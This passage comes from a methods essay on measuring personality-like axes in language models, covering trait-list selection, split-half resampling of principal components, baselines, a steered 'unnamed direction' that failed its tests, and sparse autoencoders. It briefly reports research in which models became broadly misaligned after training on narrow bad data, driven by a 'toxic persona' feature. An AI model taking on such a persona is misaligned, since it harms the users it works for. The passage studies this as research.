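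A language model can write a list of hundreds of items in minutes, but it will choose them by a language model's standard of variety, so it is less surprising if other language models also vary along those lines. The model's account of where the items came from may also be unreliable. For an earlier run of the adapter project, the team collected 152 further candidate traits, supposedly from established personality inventories. *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B* reports that only 45 came from a retrieved source. The other 107 came from a model's memory and were unverified, though some had references that looked like real instruments.

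The third option is to sample from a broad lexicon, such as the 2,818 trait adjectives that Condon and colleagues compiled. *The Content, Structure, and History of English Trait Words* offers a similar list of 2,847 words with ratings from 3,070 English speakers on 24 dimensions, which a researcher could use to balance a sample. These lexicons cover English words that describe people's traits, so they don't help someone who needs a list of roles. They also contain many rare words.

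Sampling from a lexicon still involves choices. The adapter team used a sentence-embedding model to sort 2,303 of Condon's adjectives into 40 clusters and took one random word from each. According to the project's page on *insensitive*, that word came from a cluster of 64 that also included *impolite*, *unruly* and *inoffensive*. Taking one word per cluster gives every region of meaning equal weight, much as Cattell did. A simple random sample would give more weight to regions with more words, which is the better choice under Saucier and Goldberg's premise about importance.

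A researcher could compare the three kinds of list by taking 100 traits from each source and using the same model, questions and layer. If the lists' first components differ no more than those of two random halves of one list, the source hardly matters. *Activation-space analyses* reports that the adapter team recorded activations for 134 trait prompts, with 64 questions each, in 47 minutes on one graphics processor. At that rate, recording activations for 300 traits on a small model would take less than two hours.

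### Resampling the items, step by step

Saucier split his adjectives into halves and compared people's scores on the resulting factors. With concept vectors the comparison is simpler, because the components from both halves are directions in the same activation space, and a researcher can measure the angle between them:

1. Compute one vector for each item, as usual.
2. Put near-synonyms into groups. If *afraid* goes into one half and *scared* into the other, the halves share almost the same vector and will agree partly for that reason.
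3. Assign a random half of the groups to list A and the rest to list B.
4. Subtract each half's own average and run principal component analysis on each half separately.
5. Match the components, since the second in A may correspond to the third in B. Compute the absolute cosine for every pair and choose the matching with the highest total. (*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* matches factors across three models in a similar way, using Tucker's congruence.)
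6. Record the angle between each matched pair a and b, which is arccos |a · b|.
7. Repeat with 1,000 random splits, and report the median and the 95th percentile of the angle for each component.

Here is a made-up list of eight words whose vectors differ along only two perpendicular directions.

| Word | Warmth | Energy | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| affectionate | 3 | 1 | A |
| cold | −3 | −1 | A |
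| lively | 1 | 2 | A |
| sullen | −1 | −2 | A |
| gentle | 3 | −1 | B |
| cruel | −3 | 1 | B |
| placid | 1 | −2 | B |
| pushy | −1 | 2 | B |

Over all eight words, the squared positions add up to 40 for warmth and 20 for energy, and the products of the two positions add up to zero. The first component is therefore pure warmth and explains 67 per cent of the variance. In half A the sums are 20 and 10, but the products add up to 10. The first component turns by an angle θ, where

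tan 2θ = 2 × 10 / (20 − 10) = 2

so θ is about 32 degrees. It now runs from *affectionate* and *lively* to *cold* and *sullen*. In half B it turns 32 degrees the other way and runs from *gentle* and *placid* to *cruel* and *pushy*. The two first components are 63 degrees apart, and each explains 87 per cent of the variance in its own half, so each half looks simpler than the full list. This is an unlucky split, which is why the procedure uses many.

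Components change less between random halves of a list when the list is longer. In a random half of n items, positions on two components that are uncorrelated over the full list will typically correlate at around 1/√n. This correlation and the components' shares of variance give a rough forecast of the angle between each half's component and the full list's. The forecast is about 5 degrees for the first component of Geng and colleagues' 385 scales and about 8 degrees for the first component of Claude's 171 emotions. For the same emotions in Gemma, the second component is barely larger than the third, and its forecast is about 23 degrees. The two halves' components turn in opposite directions, so the angle between them is about twice as large. These forecasts treat the items as independent and count only one competing component, so the real angles are probably larger.

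Researchers should also run the comparison using the full list with each of two random halves of the stimulus texts, which shows how much of the axes' turning comes from noise in the vectors. Neither version can detect a kind of item missing from the full list, such as ghosts, because it will be missing from each half of the list too.

### Removing a category and predicting new items

A researcher can test a suspected gap or surplus in the list by adding or removing a whole category. Lu and colleagues could drop every non-human role, rerun the analysis on the models' existing answers, and report how many degrees the first component rotated. A rotation of 5 degrees would show that the component hardly depends on roles such as ghosts and group minds, while a rotation of 60 would justify renaming it. Adding a category takes more work because the model has to answer the questions for each new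 item.

*High dimensionality structure in English language personality type nouns* reanalyses 372 nouns for kinds of people, looking for factors that remain stable when the rotation changes, when ratings are adjusted for how people use the scale, and when the targets switch between male and female. A single-factor solution was the most stable but much less informative than the 13-factor solution, which came second. Nearly half of the 13 factors had no close counterpart among the Big Five. Solutions with a few broad axes tend to do better on stability tests, so a researcher who relied on those tests alone would discard useful detail.

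Predicting where new items will fall is a stricter test. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They used regression to find the directions in its activations that best predicted the characters' scores. These directions cleanly separated adjectives known to load on opposite ends of each trait. The directions of highest variance were nearly perpendicular to these fitted directions at the last token of the prompt, and steering along them wasn't reliable. The axis of highest variance in a set of activations can thus have little to do with the traits a researcher wants to study.

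The adapter team made four predictions in advance about where *sycophantic*, *obsequious*, *power-seeking* and *corrigible* would fall. According to *Weight-space geometry*, two were right and two were wrong. The team's 34 words from Condon's lexicon, which it describes as held out, were only partly so. They were not used to define the Big Five targets, but they were among the 134 traits from which the factors came.

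A cleaner test would extract the axes from Goldberg's 100 markers alone and calculate how much of the variation among the 34 new vectors they capture:

share captured = Σ ‖Aᵀ(xᵢ − x̄)‖² / Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

The columns of A are the axes, x̄ is the average of the original list, and the sums run over the new items. If the axes captured half the variation among the original words but only a fifth among the new ones, they would mostly summarize the original list.

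### Baselines

Each baseline rules out a different explanation. A text-only baseline shows how much structure was already in the stimulus texts and doesn't require access to the model under study. In the earlier run with 100 adapters, it accounted for nearly all the match with the Big Five. A shuffled baseline shows what the procedure produces when the training data are incoherent, but requires training a second set of adapters.

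Reassigning the adapters' trait names should leave the principal components about as large as before. This baseline can therefore test whether traits land where we would expect from their labels, but not whether the components are real. *Geometry*, another page on the adapter project's website, reports that none of the real components is larger than those of the adapters with reassigned names, and mistakenly treats this as a harder test than the shuffled baseline.

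Random control directions can also overlap with the axis being tested. In the 100-adapter run, the team made a control by shuffling the weights that define the first component among the traits. This control still had a cosine of 0.45 with the first component, because the adapters vary so much along their main directions that many mixtures of them point partly the same way. The team had to remove the first three components from the control to make the comparison fair.

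### A disposition without a name

The adapter project also shows how these tests can overturn an interesting result. The team searched the space of the first five principal components for the direction farthest from all 134 traits. The nearest trait to the direction they found was *anxious*, 52.5 degrees away. The direction might represent a disposition that the model can have but English has no word for.

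Before steering along the unnamed direction, the team wrote down which results would count for and against this reading. If the model's answers showed a consistent character and stayed coherent, the model could hold characters without names. If they broke down as often as under a control, the space between the words was probably not usable. *Steering the unnamed direction* reports that in the first results, a judge model's scores moved in the predicted direction on all five Big Five scales, and the predicted and observed changes correlated at 0.81. With only five points, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, arises by chance about one time in ten.

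The team then repeated the search using rotated factors instead of principal components. The new gap was 54.8 degrees from the nearest trait, *immodest*. The table gives the steering results from *Steering the unnamed direction on the factor chart*.

| Direction | Scales that moved as predicted for the gap | Correlation with that prediction | Answers stuck in a loop at the negative extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
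| The gap | 3 of 5 | 0.74 | 42% |
| A random direction in the same space | 3 of 5 | 0.73 | 0% |
| The gap's weights shuffled among the traits | 3 of 5 | 0.48 | 0% |

The prediction fitted a random direction almost as well as it fitted the gap. Conscientiousness rose by about 2.6 points on a seven-point scale in both cases, and this shared change accounted for most of each correlation. The gap was the only direction that made the model repeat itself.

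Two other tests failed. In the first, the team used the same weights to rebuild the direction from the activations that the trait descriptions produced as prompts. The rebuilt direction was 47.8 degrees from the nearest trait, almost the same as the 47.7 degrees for shuffled weights. (This test seems to have used the earlier gap, found with principal components.) In the second, the team trained adapters for three words that might name the disposition, *cavalier*, *blasé* and *insouciant*. These were between 66 and 87 degrees from the gap, farther than traits already on the list. The draft post in the persona-curvature wiki concludes that the gap is real as geometry but "unsupported as a disposition".

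The size of the gap was weak evidence from the start. The first gap was 68.9 degrees from the nearest trait when measured in the full space instead of five dimensions, but Personality in weight space reports similar distances for new adapters trained on ordinary Big Five descriptions. The high-neuroticism adapter, for example, is 70.1 degrees from its nearest trait, *fearful*. The 134 words are also a small sample of English, so an empty region may just contain words that nobody sampled.

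### Looking for axes without trait words

Researchers can also try to derive the axes from the model's behaviour. *Persona Cartography* (July 2026) is mostly about adapters for the Big Five, but it also includes a search for axes that doesn't start from the Big Five. The team had Llama 3.1 8B hold 2,500 conversations of 15 turns with a simulated user, who had one of 25 personalities and followed one of 100 scenarios. At the end of each conversation, they asked it 72 two-choice questions, and then factor-analysed the answers. They found four factors, which they called tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution.

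This table resembles a psychologist's much more than a table of concept vectors does. Each row is a conversation and each column is a question, so the number of observations is clear, and the model's behavior varies without instructions to play a character. The answers within each factor were reasonably consistent (Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this, ranged from 0.72 to 0.87), and the factors partly replicated in other models. The team then trained one adapter to raise initiative and another to lower it. The first worked, the second was weaker and less specific, and both also reduced epistemic caution.

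The team now has to choose questions, users and scenarios instead of trait words. If no question concerns humour, humour can't form a factor, and if no user is hostile, the model has few chances to show differences in how it handles hostility. As with words, the team could check whether the factors depend on the selection by splitting the 72 questions into halves and comparing the results, or by leaving out a quarter of the scenarios.

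*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) measures what agents do and how they write instead of asking them questions. It finds six factors. An agent high on *Deliberate* analyses what it has just observed before it acts, and one high on *Talkative* writes in full sentences. Two of the factors explain 78 per cent of the variance in 31 measurements of how the agents work, and the other four explain 71 per cent of the variance in a second set of measurements, which covers wording. Because the paper analyses the two sets separately, no factor could combine a way of working with a way of writing.

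Sparse autoencoders go further and dispense with questions and chosen measurements. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation x from a large dictionary of directions dᵢ, using only a few at a time:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, and fᵢ(x) measures how strongly feature i is present. These values are never negative, and most are zero for any given token. In the basic version, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus λ Σ fᵢ(x), a penalty on using many features. In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used such features to study models that became broadly misaligned after training on bad data from a narrow domain. One feature that controlled the behaviour was most active on text about morally questionable characters, and they called it a toxic persona.

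Such a feature can appear without anyone listing *toxic* in advance. But the autoencoder learns from a text corpus, and it reduces its error most by giving directions to whatever is common there. The penalty λ and the size of the dictionary affect whether anger gets one feature or ten. The random starting point also matters. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that, for one large dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the features were shared between different starting points. Researchers must then still choose a list, by deciding which of many thousands of features concern character, usually from short English descriptions that another model wrote.

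### The case for human words

Human words make an axis easier to understand and easier to refute. The adapter team chose Goldberg's markers because each has a published factor and direction against which the results could be checked, and the results largely failed to match. The gap had no such standard, so the team had to invent names before it could test any. Human words also make studies comparable, since other researchers can use the same words in a new model. Thousands of these words already have human ratings.

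The drawback is that words for people may miss what is distinctive about models. *Persona Cartography* predicts that the main traits of language models will differ from those of humans. Its results support this a little, since one of its four factors is a tendency to lecture, which is not among the Big Five. Still, all four factors have ordinary English names, and anyone who wanted to train or monitor them would have to describe them in words.

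A sensible compromise is to put a fixed core on every list, such as Goldberg's 100 markers, and add items suited to the population under study. Test-makers similarly use shared questions to put different exams on one scale. With a common core, researchers could measure how much of a newly discovered axis, such as initiative, lies within the space of the human traits.
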